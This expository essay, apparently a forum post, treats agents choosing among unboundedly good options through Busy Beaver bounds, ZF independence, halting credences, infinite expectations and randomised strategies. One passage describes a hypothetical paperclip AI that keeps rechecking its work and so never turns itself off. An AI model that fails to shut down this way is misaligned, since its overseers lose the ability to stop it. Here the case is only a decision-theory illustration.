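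The size of this output is hard to estimate. Moews stated that D(99) is greater than a tower of 30,419 twos, and that D(D(99)) is far greater than a number from just above level ε₀ of the fast-growing hierarchy. That number is an upper limit on the output of the entry by Heiner Marxen, who had helped find the five-state Busy Beaver champion. Googology Wiki notes that neither of Moews's claims has an accessible proof. It also credits Rohan Ridenour with showing that a 1,015-state Turing machine halts with more 1s on its tape than Loader's number.

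Loader could not have written his evaluator in the calculus itself. If one program in the calculus could evaluate every program in the calculus, a second could use it to run the nth program on the input n and add 1. The second program would also have a number, and when run on that number it would have to output 1 more than it does, which is impossible. The guarantee that Loader's searches end therefore comes from mathematics outside the language he searched.

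### Searching every proof up to a length

A proposal from the discussion of Sudhir's agent applies a similar idea to set theory. It starts with ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice, and adds a large cardinal axiom, which asserts that certain very large infinite sets exist. A program then goes through every proof in this system of at most 3↑↑↑3 symbols, a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. It runs every Turing machine that one of these proofs shows to halt, and answers with the longest running time. The program is fairly short, since it only has to generate strings of symbols, check which ones are valid proofs, and run the machines. Its slowness doesn't matter to an agent that is waiting to spend its resource, because the search counts as part of the wait.

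Call this search S, and let L be the limit on the length of the proofs. S takes longer than any machine that the theory can prove halts using a proof of at most L symbols. The theory therefore has no proof of that length that S halts. If it had one, S would have to run itself and take longer than itself. So an agent that accepts only proofs within the limit must refuse to run S. It can justify running S if it also assumes that every machine the theory proves to halt does halt. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory cannot prove this assumption unless it is inconsistent.

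Adding that assumption as an axiom gives a stronger theory, which has its own search and can be strengthened in the same way. The agent can also always raise the length limit. It now faces an endless list of theories and limits instead of an endless list of numbers. Stopping may be easier in the list of theories, because each new axiom could be false, a risk that choosing a larger number doesn't carry.

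The agent has to trust that the theory is right about halting, which is a stronger condition than consistency. The person who described the proposal thought consistency was enough to make the answer well defined. But if ZF is consistent, so is ZF plus the false statement that ZF is inconsistent. This second theory proves that a machine searching ZF for a contradiction will halt, but the machine runs forever, and S would run forever with it. A commenter on Aaronson's 2016 post raised the same distinction between consistency and being right about halting for Yedidia's machine.

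### What a theory leaves open

A machine that never halts has no completed run to serve as proof, so proving that it runs forever takes some other argument. No consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove this for every machine that never halts. If such a theory existed, we could solve the halting problem by running any given machine while searching the theory for a proof that it never halts, because eventually either the machine would halt or the search would find a proof.

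*A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (Yedidia, 2015) describes a machine with 340,943 states, which set an upper bound on the size of the smallest machine with this property. A year later, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in a paper with the same title, lowered the bound to 7,910 states, slightly fewer than the 7,918 that Aaronson had first announced.

They estimated that a direct search for a contradiction in ZFC would have needed millions of states, so they instead encoded a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman. They also had the machine write a program on its tape and then interpret it, which cut the number of states roughly tenfold. Concluding that the machine runs forever requires assuming that SRP, a theory stronger than ZFC, is consistent. The result also depends on a theorem for which Friedman has not published a proof, according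 to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

The machine hadn't halted after running for about a day, but Aaronson warned against treating this as evidence that ZFC is consistent. Another machine built with the same tools, which tested whether all perfect squares are less than 5, ran for more than an hour before it reached 9 and halted.

Also in May 2016, Stefan O'Rear produced a 1,919-state machine and then the 748-state one. By August 2025 the record was Andrew J. Wade's 432 states. BusyBeaverWiki reports that in September 2026 a Twitter user known as Mira claimed to have used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find machines with 387, 314 and then 256 states. A 254-state machine with a formal proof followed on 13 October. Elliot Glazer reduced the record to 230 states on 19 October. Two days later Vladimir Reshetnikov reduced it to 215, with a proof formalised using Claude.

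If ZF is sound, it cannot prove the value of BB(n), measured in steps, for any n from 215 upwards. It can prove the values up to BB(5), but nobody knows the smallest n for which it cannot. Aaronson (2025), in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, wondered whether that n might be as small as 7, 8 or 9.

An agent that wants to halt loses nothing by avoiding Reshetnikov's machine, which runs forever if ZF is consistent. But if the agent can only use ZF in its proofs, it cannot identify a 215-state program and prove that no other halting program of that size runs longer. If someone told the agent the value of BB(215), it could run Reshetnikov's machine for that many steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that ZF is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki credits this observation to Oscar Cunningham.

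### Weighing the chance of halting

An agent that has no proof of whether a program halts can assign a probability to its halting and compare expected utilities. Suppose the agent can choose among three programs, and a program that never halts yields 0. The agent is certain that A halts after 10^6 steps. It assigns probability 0.9 to B halting after 10^9 steps and 0.5 to C halting after 10^100 steps. Otherwise, each runs forever.

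| Program | Steps if it halts | Credence | Expected utility if utility is t | Expected utility if utility is 1 − 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^6 | 1 | 10^6 | 0.999999 |
| B | 10^9 | 0.9 | 9 × 10^8 | about 0.9 |
| C | 10^100 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^99 | about 0.5 |

If utility equals the running time t, C wins easily, but there are better options. A program that the agent gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of running for 10^1,000 steps has an expected utility of 10^997. If the agent can always find a longer run whose credence is not too much lower, it still has no best option, and each increase in expected utility makes it less likely to get anything.

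If utility is 1 − 1/t, A is the better choice. However long another program ran before halting, it could add at most a millionth to A's payoff, so the agent should not switch to any program with more than a one-in-a-million chance of running forever. As in the 1 − r game, bounded utility is not enough to give the agent a best choice. The agent must also be less certain that programs with longer runs will halt.

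Suppose, for example, that the agent's credence in halting drops by one billionth each time the running time doubles. With utility 1 − 1/t, its best choice is a run of about 700 million steps, which it is almost certain will halt. With utility t, it should keep doubling the running time until its credence is nearly zero. Its best choice is then a run of about 2^(10^9) steps, which has roughly a 1 in 700 million chance of halting, so the agent will almost certainly get nothing.

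The two agents also need different levels of precision in their credences. The agent with utility t prefers C to B as long as its credence in C is above about 9 × 10^−92, so an estimate of 0.5 could be ninety orders of magnitude too high without changing the decision. For the agent with utility 1 − 1/t, an error of a millionth can change the decision. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the odds that an unproved program halts that precisely, so this agent has a reason to prefer programs with proofs.

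### When the expected utility diverges

The agent in the example knew how long each program would run if it halted. Usually the agent would have to spread its credence over many possible running times, and then the expected utility of even a single program may not be a finite number.

Peter de Blanc proved a general result of this kind in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). His agent chooses an input to an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers, and the agent's utility depends on the output. It has seen the outputs for a finite number of inputs, and it gives some positive credence to every computable function that fits them. The credences may shrink as the hypotheses become more complicated, but they must stay above some positive computable function. If the absolute value of the agent's utility also exceeds some unbounded computable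 function of the output, the expected utility of every input is undefined.

Expected utility diverges because the Busy Beaver numbers grow so fast. Some hypotheses that take about n bits to describe predict an output close to BB(n). The agent's credence in such a hypothesis might be around 2^(−n), but BB(n) grows faster than any computable function. If utility equals the output, the product of credence and utility therefore keeps growing with n, and the sum of these products has no finite value. Making utility the logarithm of the output doesn't help, because the logarithm of BB(n) also outgrows every computable function. A computable utility function avoids the problem only if it is bounded.

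The condition on credences is hard for a computer to avoid. If a program calculates the agent's credences and they are all positive, then they form a positive computable function, so the condition holds. The agent can avoid it by giving some hypotheses zero credence, but that would mean ruling out very long outputs in advance, without evidence against them.

The same reasoning applies when the waiting agent considers a program such as Antihydra, a six-state machine that is not known to halt or to run forever. If the agent's credence that Antihydra halts at a given time depends in this way on the length of the shortest description of that time, the expected wait is infinite. An agent with utility t would then prefer Antihydra to any program with a known running time, but could not rank it against another program with an infinite expectation. This infinity comes from the agent's ignorance about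 a deterministic program, but an agent can also produce an infinite expectation by randomising among options it fully understands.

### Where the credences could come from

One possible starting point is the proportion of all programs that halt. In *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (2006), Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov gave a fast procedure that correctly decides halting for nearly all Turing machines of a certain kind, with the share approaching 100 per cent as the number of states grows. These machines use a tape with a left-hand end. A random machine with many states tends to enter new states for a while, and its head meanwhile moves left and right as if following coin tosses. The head usually runs off the end of the tape before the machine repeats a state.

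That is little help to an agent seeking a long wait, because a machine with n states that stops before repeating a state has run for at most n steps. The argument also doesn't carry over to the Busy Beaver machines described earlier, whose tape is endless in both directions. Alexander Rybalov showed in 2007 that, in any such model, no procedure can determine whether a machine halts for a share of machines that approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast.

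In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), Cristian Calude and Michael Stay assumed a computable probability distribution over running times. For any k, one can then compute a time T such that a random program of a given length that is still running at T has a probability below 2^(−k) of ever halting. They also showed that the late times at which programs of a given length can halt are sparse. There are at most 2^N programs of N bits, so they can halt at no more than 2^N different times, and the fraction of all times up to t that these make up approaches zero as t grows.

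The bound depends on the assumed distribution, and no computable distribution accounts for the Busy Beaver champions, which for large enough programs are still running long after any computable time T. The bound also applies only to random programs. An agent that writes a program to count to 10^100 knows that it will halt, even if such programs are rare among those of the same length.

For a particular program, the agent can look for evidence in the program itself. Space Needle, another undecided six-state machine, halts only if a certain sequence reaches a power of 2. BusyBeaverWiki reports that in September 2026 a contributor followed the sequence for 100 million terms without finding one. No term was divisible by 2 more than 25 times, which is about what one would expect of random numbers. The last term was about 94 million binary digits long, and a random number of that length has roughly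 a 1 in 2^94,000,000 chance of being a power of 2.

With utility 1 − 1/t, the agent can ignore Space Needle, but with utility t it may not be able to. If the machine stores each number as a row of that many 1s, as small machines often do, one pass over the row takes about 2^94,000,000 steps, enough to offset the tiny chance of halting. The estimate of that chance also assumes that the sequence behaves like random numbers, and the agent's doubt about that assumption is surely much greater than 1 in 2^94,000,000.

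*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, gives the most general account of such credences. It treats credences in mathematical statements as prices in a market that opens every day. A statement's price is what a trader pays for a ticket worth 1 if the statement is true. The credences count as good if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper includes an algorithm that produces such credences.

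If an efficient procedure generates a series of programs, one a day, and all of them halt, the algorithm's credence that each day's program halts approaches 1. The algorithm can therefore learn that programs of a certain kind halt without waiting for each one, even if they take far too long to run. If the theory can prove that every program in the series runs forever, the credences approach 0. But these guarantees concern the long run, and there is no computable date by which the credences become reliable. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use.

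They also leave a problem with programs when the theory cannot prove whether they halt. Reshetnikov's 215-state machine is an example if the algorithm uses ZF. For any number of steps N, ZF can prove that the machine does not halt within N steps, so the algorithm's credence that it does falls to 0. But ZF cannot prove that the machine never halts, and the algorithm's credence in any statement that ZF cannot refute approaches a limit above 0. If that limit is p, the agent ends up with a credence of p that the machine will halt after more than N steps, whatever N is. With utility t, it will prefer this machine to any program with a known running time, however small p is, because p × N can be arbitrarily large. With utility 1 − 1/t, it values the machine at no more than p, so a program that it is sure will halt after a million steps is the better choice unless p is above 0.999999.

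## The choice as a probability distribution

An agent can also choose at random. This model represents the agent only as a probability distribution over its options and leaves out how the agent draws an option from that distribution. Because the model includes no program with a size or a running time, the Busy Beaver bound doesn't apply.

The agent can randomise deliberately or rely on accident. Armstrong's *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* lists both policies. In the first, the agent fixes a probability distribution over future days and leaves Hell on a day drawn from it. In the second, it resolves to accept all of God's deals and counts on saying the wrong thing by accident one day. If the chance of such a slip is one in a thousand each day, the agent stays for 1,000 days on average, and its chance of staying forever is 0.

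Probability theory normally requires a distribution to be countably additive. This means that if no two events in an infinite list can happen together, their chances must add up to the chance that one of them happens. This rules out the most natural way of choosing a whole number at random, which is to make every number equally likely.

### No fair draw from the whole numbers

No uniform probability distribution exists over the whole numbers, so an agent cannot avoid favouring some numbers by giving each the same chance, p. If p is 0, the chances add up to 0 instead of 1. If p is greater than 0, any collection of more than 1/p numbers has a total chance above 1. The exception is a distribution that is only finitely additive, which can give each number probability 0 and the whole set probability 1.

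The agent therefore has to favour some numbers over others. Since the probabilities of naming 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1, the running total must pass 0.99 at some number N. The agent then has at least a 99 per cent chance of naming a number no greater than N, even though infinitely many numbers are greater. Choosing the probabilities therefore amounts to choosing roughly how high to go, which is the decision the agent hoped to leave to chance.

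### Adding one to every draw

Whatever distribution the agent uses, it could do better on every draw by adding 1 to the number drawn.

The new rule is still better if the agent makes a fresh draw for it. Its chance of naming more than n equals the old rule's chance of naming n or more. This is at least the old rule's chance of naming more than n, and it is higher whenever the old rule has some chance of naming n. Economists call this relation stochastic dominance. An agent whose utility rises with the number should prefer the new rule, and should then prefer adding 2 to adding 1. The agent can also improve any distribution in the 1 − r game by halving every r, and in the waiting game by waiting an extra year. These games therefore have no best distribution, just as they have no best option.

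### Averages below the supremum

Randomising doesn't help an agent with bounded utility reach the supremum of that utility either. Call the supremum M, and suppose every option falls short of it. If the agent has probability p of getting an option that falls short by d, its average shortfall is at least pd, so its expected utility is at most M − pd, which is less than M.

If the agent draws r from a continuous range, each single value may have probability 0, so the proof needs another step. For some positive whole number k, the agent must have a positive chance of falling short by more than 1/k. Otherwise, by countable additivity, its chance of falling short at all would be 0, which is impossible because every option falls short. The average shortfall is therefore positive here too.

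The agent's expected utility is below the supremum M, so at least one option has a utility higher than that expected utility. The agent would do better to choose this option outright.

Suppose the waiting agent tosses a coin every year and spends its resource on the first tails. Waiting s years gives a utility of s/(1 + s), so this plan has an expected utility of about 0.614. Its average wait is two years, but waiting exactly two years gives 0.667. If the coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time, the average wait rises to 100 years and the expected utility to about 0.963, but a fixed wait of only 27 years gives 0.964. The randomising agent does worse despite its longer average wait because it sometimes stops very early, and the extra utility from very long waits doesn't make up for this.

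If utility is unbounded but the distribution's expected utility is finite, some single option again does better, because for any finite number there is an option with a higher utility. So a distribution can have a higher expected utility than every single option only if its expected utility is infinite.

### Wei Dai's coins

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, described a distribution of this kind in the replies to Armstrong. The agent writes a 1 on a piece of paper and tosses a coin repeatedly, adding a 0 after the 1 for every head. At the first tail, it stops and hands the paper to Omega, who gives the agent the amount of utility written on it. If the agent runs out of space, it asks Omega for more paper.

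| Heads before the first tail | Number named | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 1/8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1/16 | 62.5 |
| k | 10^k | 1/2^(k+1) | 5^k/2 |

Each contribution is five times the one before, so the mean is infinite. The procedure is a version of the St Petersburg game in which the payoffs grow faster than the usual doubling.

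The agent usually names a small number. It names 1 half the time, and 1,000 or less 15 times in 16. To exceed 10^100 it needs at least 101 heads before the first tail, which has a probability of 2^−101, or about 1 in 2.5 × 10^30. An agent that names 10^100 outright will almost certainly get far more than this one.

To see where the infinite mean comes from, suppose the agent stops after 100 tosses even if none has come up tails. The mean is then finite, about 9 × 10^69. Eight-ninths of it comes from the sequence of 100 heads, which has a chance of about 1 in 1.3 × 10^30. Raising the limit on tosses increases the mean by adding even larger numbers with even smaller chances.

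Still, Wei Dai's procedure has a higher expected utility than any number the agent could name, which no distribution achieves in the bounded games. Armstrong at first doubted whether a bounded agent could carry out the procedure, but later accepted that it seemed sound. His main objection was that the agent could add 1 to the result, so it faced the same problem again, now choosing among distributions instead of numbers.

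### Are all infinite expectations equal?

Adding 1 to every draw from Wei Dai's procedure leaves its infinite mean infinite, so an agent that compares gambles only by their expected utilities is indifferent between the procedure and the same procedure with a bonus of 1. The procedure is then a best choice for that agent, since no strategy can have a higher expected utility. Wei Dai asked what use Busy Beaver numbers were for generating large numbers if a simple randomised strategy already had infinite expected utility.

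But many other strategies would be equally good. The agent could toss a coin 100 times, follow Wei Dai's procedure if every toss came up heads, and otherwise name 1. The expected utility would still be infinite, because multiplying an infinite quantity by a tiny positive probability doesn't make it finite.

Wei Dai took this further. If there is some chance that an Omega exists that can grant any amount of utility, there must also be some chance that an Omega will decide, unprompted, to grant the agent a random amount from the same distribution. The agent then has infinite expected utility whatever it does. If all infinite expectations are equal, every other decision is pointless too.

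Armstrong answered that hypothetical gifts are irrelevant because we care about the impact of our actions. That is sensible, but it means the agent can't just compare totals, since two infinite totals don't show what difference its action made. It needs a way to rank infinite gambles, so that, for example, St Petersburg plus a dollar is better than St Petersburg alone. But then adding 1 to Wei Dai's procedure improves it, adding 2 improves it more, and the agent again has no best option.

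Armstrong told anyone who disliked comparing infinite expectations to consider the 1 − r game instead, where every gamble has a finite expectation. Wei Dai doubted that this game corresponded to any real problem. Armstrong suggested an AI that gets a utility of 1 for making a paperclip and then turning itself off, and 0 otherwise. If the AI can never be completely sure that it made the paperclip, checking again may slightly raise its chance of success, but if it checks forever, it never turns itself off and gets 0. Wei Dai saw no reason to build such an AI. Another commenter replied that a designer might naively think it a clever way to make a machine do one job and nothing else. Tossing a coin to decide when to stop checking wouldn't solve this AI's problem, because for any such random rule, some fixed number of checks would do better.

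### Ranking infinite gambles

Wei Dai also asked for a mathematical definition of when one infinite expectation is better than another. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's 2008 relative expectation theory provides one for gambles that depend on the same chance events. In each possible case, the agent subtracts one gamble's payoff from the other's and multiplies the difference by the probability of that case. It then adds up the results, without calculating a total for each gamble. For Wei Dai's procedure with and without the bonus, the difference is 1 in every case, so the relative expectation of taking the bonus over not taking it is 1. If the agent writes two zeros for each head instead of one, the relative expectation of the longer numbers over the shorter ones is infinite.

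The method can fail when the gambles use separate coins. Suppose two agents each follow Wei Dai's procedure with their own coin, and one of them adds 1 to the result. The cases in which this agent comes out ahead add an infinite amount to the sum, and the cases in which it falls behind subtract an infinite amount, so the sum has no definite value. Yet the odds favour the agent that adds 1.

Stochastic dominance gives the right answer here because it compares only the odds, but it can't rank every pair of gambles. For example, a variant of Wei Dai's procedure could begin with a 2 instead of a 1 and use a coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time. Its mean would also be infinite. The variant is certain to name a number greater than 1, whereas the original has only an even chance of doing so, but the variant is less likely to name a number greater than 10^100, so neither procedure dominates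 the other.

Some gambles have no expectation, not even an infinite one. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a coin until the first head. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n if n is odd and loses 2^n/n if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + .... The series adds up to about 0.69 in this order, but its terms can be reordered to add up to any number, and nothing in the game determines the order.

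According to *Making Do Without Expectations*, Kenny Easwaran showed in 2008 that the Pasadena game nevertheless has a weak expectation, which is about 0.69. This means that for any margin, however small, the chance that the average payoff lies within that margin of the weak expectation approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. The paper also proves that some similar gambles have no weak expectation.

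Wei Dai's procedure has no finite weak expectation, because the average result tends to keep growing as the agent repeats the procedure. But weak expectations can still help the agent compare two versions of it. If Omega added a Pasadena payoff to the agent's utility, based on the same number of tosses, the two versions would differ by a Pasadena game. Colyvan's sum would depend on the order of the cases, but Easwaran's method would give the added payoff a value of 0.69.

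Both methods go beyond the standard axioms of decision theory. In *Complex Expectations*, Hajek and Nover report Terrence Fine's proof that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena and St Petersburg games. An agent that follows only those axioms could value the St Petersburg game at 3 or at a billion. It needs some further principle to rank such gambles, and some very plausible principles conflict.

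### Christiano's impossibility results

*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the game isn't strictly a paradox because no formal contradiction follows from it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, derived contradictions by adding a few assumptions about preferences.

Wei Dai's coins can illustrate his first result. Suppose the agent has finished tossing and has 1,000 on its paper. Before handing the paper over, it may toss the coin once more. Heads adds another zero, but tails erases all the zeros and leaves 1. The extra toss has an expected value of 5,000.5, so the agent should accept it. The same reasoning applies to any other number on the paper, so the procedure with the extra toss seems better than the procedure without it.

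But the two procedures have the same odds. Half the time, the extra toss leaves the agent with 1. To end with 10, the agent must have had 1 and then tossed a head, which has a probability of 1/4. To end with 100, it must have had 10 and then tossed a head, which has a probability of 1/8, and so on. If the agent cares only about the odds, the two procedures are the same option to it, so it has to prefer that option to itself.

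Christiano's proof uses three assumptions. The first is that the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A. The second is that there is an endless series of outcomes, each so much better than the one before that the agent would trade the earlier one for a coin flip between the later one and some fixed poor outcome. The third, which Christiano calls dominance, is that if each gamble on one list is worse than its counterpart on another, a random draw from the first list is worse than a draw with the same odds from the second. These assumptions conflict even if the agent has no utility function and can't compare some pairs of gambles.

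An agent could reject dominance for infinite lists and still rank gambles by stochastic dominance. It would be indifferent to the extra toss, which leaves the odds unchanged, but would want to add 1 to every draw. This seems the most natural response to the first result, although the agent would turn down the extra toss in advance and then want to make it after seeing its number, whatever that number was.

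Christiano's results for agents that also face unboundedly bad outcomes are harder to avoid. For example, a gamble might offer a 1/2 chance of gaining 1, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If the agent pairs each gain with the next loss, the probability-weighted averages of the pairs are −1/3, −3 and increasingly large losses. Every pair is worse than getting nothing, so the whole gamble should be no better than getting nothing. But the agent could instead leave the gain of 1 on its own and pair each loss with the next gain. Each part then has an average of at least 1, so the whole gamble should be at least as good as gaining 1.

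This contradiction needs only a weak form of dominance. If every part of a gamble is at least as good as some fixed outcome, the gamble is at least as good as that outcome, and likewise for "at most as good". Violating this principle would be strange, because the agent could judge a gamble bad while judging every part of it good.

Christiano considers bounding utility the easiest solution, but notes that this is a claim about what the agent wants, and the agent may not be free to change what it wants. He suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility might do better to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and stop ranking gambles altogether. He later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

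A common reply is to keep unbounded utility but allow only gambles with finite expectations. This may be reasonable for an agent's beliefs about the world, if the agent thinks extremely good and bad outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. It is less convincing when Omega has promised to honour any number and the agent has a coin. Capping the number of tosses would keep the mean finite, but someone would have to choose the cap. With a cap of n tosses, the mean of Wei Dai's procedure is (9 × 5^n − 1)/8, so every cap is worse than the next one up.

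### Jove's randomiser

Philosophers of religion have debated the same use of chance, because many of them think God could always have created a better world. In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (1994), Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder imagine Jove, a good, all-knowing and all-powerful being in this position. He rules out worlds that fail certain standards, such as worlds where some people's lives are not worth living. He numbers the remaining worlds from the worst upwards and builds a device to select one at random. The device picks world 777, which then comes into being.

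The Howard-Snyders argue that Jove may still be morally unsurpassable, and they compare him with several rivals. Juno uses an identical device and gets world 999. Her world is better than Jove's, but only by luck, so she isn't a better being. Thor creates world 888 without a device. If he does so because 888 is better than 777, the same reasoning should lead him to prefer 999 to 888, and so on without end, so he will never create anything. If he just likes the waterfalls in world 888, that doesn't make him better than Jove either.

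*The Problem of No Best World* (Rowe 1994) replied that Thor has a higher standard than Jove. Jove included worlds 1 to 777 among those his device could select, so he was willing to accept worlds that Thor would not. In *Can God be Free?* (2002), Rowe defends the principle behind this reply, that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible. He concludes that if there is no best world to create, God can't both exist and be the creator of a world.

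In *The Real Problem of No Best World* (1996), the Howard-Snyders responded to Rowe's first paper by asking why Thor's standard should begin at 888. The reason can't be that 888 is better than 887, since 889 is also better than 888. Thor could instead rely on a general moral principle, such as rejecting every world that contains pointless suffering. But if there are only finitely many such principles, Jove can adopt the most demanding one, and the Howard-Snyders saw no reason to think there are infinitely many.

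Even if Jove has the highest possible standard, he still has to choose the odds. Kraay (2006), in *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds*, describes a rival who uses Jove's device but adds 1 to the result. Armstrong makes the same objection to Wei Dai, and both succeed because the rival's odds dominate the original ones. In *Can God Choose a World at Random?* (2008), Kraay adds that if God picked a randomiser at random, He would need another randomiser to do it, and so on without end. Kraay concludes that God could defensibly choose at random only if exactly one randomiser were available, which he finds extremely implausible.

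The Howard-Snyders don't explain how Jove's device works, but it can't give every world the same chance. If it tossed a fair coin until the first tail and created the world whose number matched the number of tosses, it would create world 1 half the time and world 777 with a probability of 2^−777. Jove could make higher numbers more likely, but he could always have set better odds.

The Howard-Snyders anticipated the endless series of randomisers and suggested that Jove might end it by picking a device arbitrarily. They then admitted that he could just as well have picked world 777 arbitrarily, without a device. This seems right, because although the randomiser helps to explain why Jove and Juno are equally good despite creating different worlds, it gives Jove no reason to settle for one set of odds when better ones are available. In the story he can use any odds he likes, but an agent that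 runs on a computer can use only odds that some program can produce.

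## Programs that toss coins

The sceptic in *Utility functions without a maximum* asked whether a Turing machine differs from a probability distribution over actions. A Turing machine that tosses coins fits both models, so one can compare the models by asking which distributions such a machine can produce and how much it gains over a machine without coins.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), a paper on game theory with costly computation, gives the machine two inputs: the player's private information and an endless string of 0s and 1s that represents tosses of a fair coin. The output is a deterministic function of the two, so all the randomness comes from the string. If the machine never halts, its output is written as ω. A machine that halts has read only finitely many tosses, and the paper's record of a run includes only those. For a lone agent with no private information,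 the tosses are the only input needed, and ω means that the agent never spends its resource.

### Which distributions come from programs

Each sequence of k tosses has probability 2^−k, and the probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to it. Wei Dai's procedure writes a 1, adds a zero for every head and stops at the first tail. It outputs 100 only if the tosses are head, head, tail, which has probability 1/8. If the probabilities of all the outputs add up to 1, the program halts almost surely and gives a distribution over the options. If they add up to less, the remainder is the probability of ω. A program that halts without using its coins gives one output probability 1.

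Most distributions do not come from any program. A program is a finite text, so one can list all programs in order of length, but no list contains every distribution. This holds even for the distributions that, for each positive integer n, put probability 2^−n on either 2n − 1 or 2n. Given any list of these, one can build a new distribution of the same kind by putting probability 2^−n, for each n, on whichever of the two numbers has probability 0 in the nth distribution listed, so the new distribution differs from every one on the list.

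No program produces the following distribution. For each n, it puts probability 2^−n on 2n if the nth Turing machine halts, and on 2n − 1 if it doesn't. If a program produced this distribution, we could find out whether the nth machine halts by running the program on more and more sequences of tosses until it output 2n or 2n − 1. Turing proved that no such method exists.

A program can, however, produce any distribution that a program can calculate. This follows from a more general result in *Probabilistic recursive functions*. For example, to act with probability 1/3, which is 0.010101... in binary, the agent tosses a coin repeatedly, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and compares each toss with the next binary digit. It stops at the first mismatch, and acts if the toss is 0 and the digit is 1. The probability of acting is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., which is 1/3, and the agent needs two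 tosses on average.

So the models differ, because an agent that is a program can use only computable probabilities. This restriction matters little when utility is bounded. For any distribution over whole numbers, some program's probabilities differ from it by an arbitrarily small total amount, so its expected utility is almost the same. When utility is unbounded, extremely unlikely outputs can contribute most of the expected utility, so a tiny difference in probabilities can change it greatly.

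The restriction also assumes that a program makes the random draw. Halpern and Pass note that game theorists more often use mixed strategies, in which a player draws a deterministic strategy at random, than strategies that randomise during play. The two are usually equivalent, though they can differ when using randomness reduces a player's payoff. But if something outside the agent can draw the agent's program from any distribution, the agent can have any distribution over whole numbers, because every number has a program that prints it.

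### Always halting and almost surely halting

The procedure for 1/3 never ends if the tosses match the digits forever. This has probability 0, but no finite number of tosses rules it out. Wei Dai's procedure likewise runs forever if every toss is a head. Rewriting such programs to halt on every sequence of tosses would leave them with only finitely many possible outputs.

To see why, take a program that halts on every endless sequence of tosses. Call a finite sequence open if the program tosses again after getting exactly that sequence. Suppose infinitely many sequences were open. Then infinitely many of them would start with the same toss, infinitely many of those would share a second toss, and so on. These shared tosses would form an endless sequence on which the program keeps tossing and never halts, which contradicts the assumption. So only finitely many sequences are open, and the program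 has only finitely many possible runs, each with one output.

This is a case of König's lemma, which Dénes Kőnig published in 1927: an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point contains an infinite path. So an always-halting program has a maximum number of tosses, k, and all its probabilities are multiples of 2^−k. It can't produce a probability of exactly 1/3, for example. It also has a highest output, which a program without coins can find by trying every sequence of tosses. That output is therefore below the Busy Beaver bound for a slightly longer program.

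An agent that wants to draw from infinitely many numbers therefore needs a program that halts only almost surely. This answers a question that Armstrong put to Wei Dai in the comments on *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*. Armstrong had found a claim on Wikipedia that the integers an always-halting nondeterministic Turing machine can compute from a blank tape are bounded. A nondeterministic machine may have several permitted next steps, and "always-halting" means that it halts on every path through them, however unlikely. Wei Dai replied that the coin procedure probably isn't always-halting in this sense, since it doesn't halt if the coin keeps landing heads, even though it halts with probability 1. Armstrong agreed that this was probably the answer.

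They were right, and the two claims are compatible. The theorem gives each always-halting machine its own bound, and Wei Dai's procedure has none because it isn't such a machine. In a follow-up post, *Higher than the most high*, Armstrong (2013) credited Wei Dai with the point and described his own earlier solution as one for a deterministic agent.

The endless run of heads may still seem worrying, particularly in the Hell example, where Armstrong gives staying forever a utility of −∞. Expected utility calculations usually treat an outcome with probability 0 as adding nothing to the average, even if its utility is −∞. An agent that rejects this convention could cap the number of tosses, but it would prefer a coin guaranteed to land tails eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1976 that nobody could implement such a process.

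### A ceiling on randomising

A program that halts almost surely may have no highest output, but its largest outputs must be very unlikely. Nobody in the exchange worked out how unlikely, though one can derive an upper bound by the same method of trying every sequence of coin tosses.

Let P be a coin-tossing program of n bits that halts almost surely, and choose a small probability 2^−k. A second program, without coins, runs P on every sequence of tosses in parallel, so that a long run doesn't hold up the others. Whenever a run halts, the second program adds the probability of the tosses used in that run to a total. Because P halts with probability 1, the total eventually reaches at least 1 − 2^−k. The second program then stops and outputs N, the largest number P has produced so far. The remaining sequences have a combined probability of at most 2^−k, so P outputs more than N with at most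 that probability.

For Wei Dai's procedure and k = 100, the search stops after finding the outputs for 0 to 99 heads, and N is 10^99. The agent exceeds N only if it tosses at least 100 heads before the first tail, which has a probability of exactly 2^−100.

The second program contains P, the number k and a fixed amount of code for the search. Writing k and marking where it ends takes about 2 log₂ k bits. Since the second program always halts, N can't be greater than BB(n + 2 log₂ k + c), where BB is the largest output for a given number of bits and c is the length of the fixed code. The number of bits grows slowly as the probability shrinks. Even for a probability of 2^−1,000,000, writing k adds only about 40 bits.

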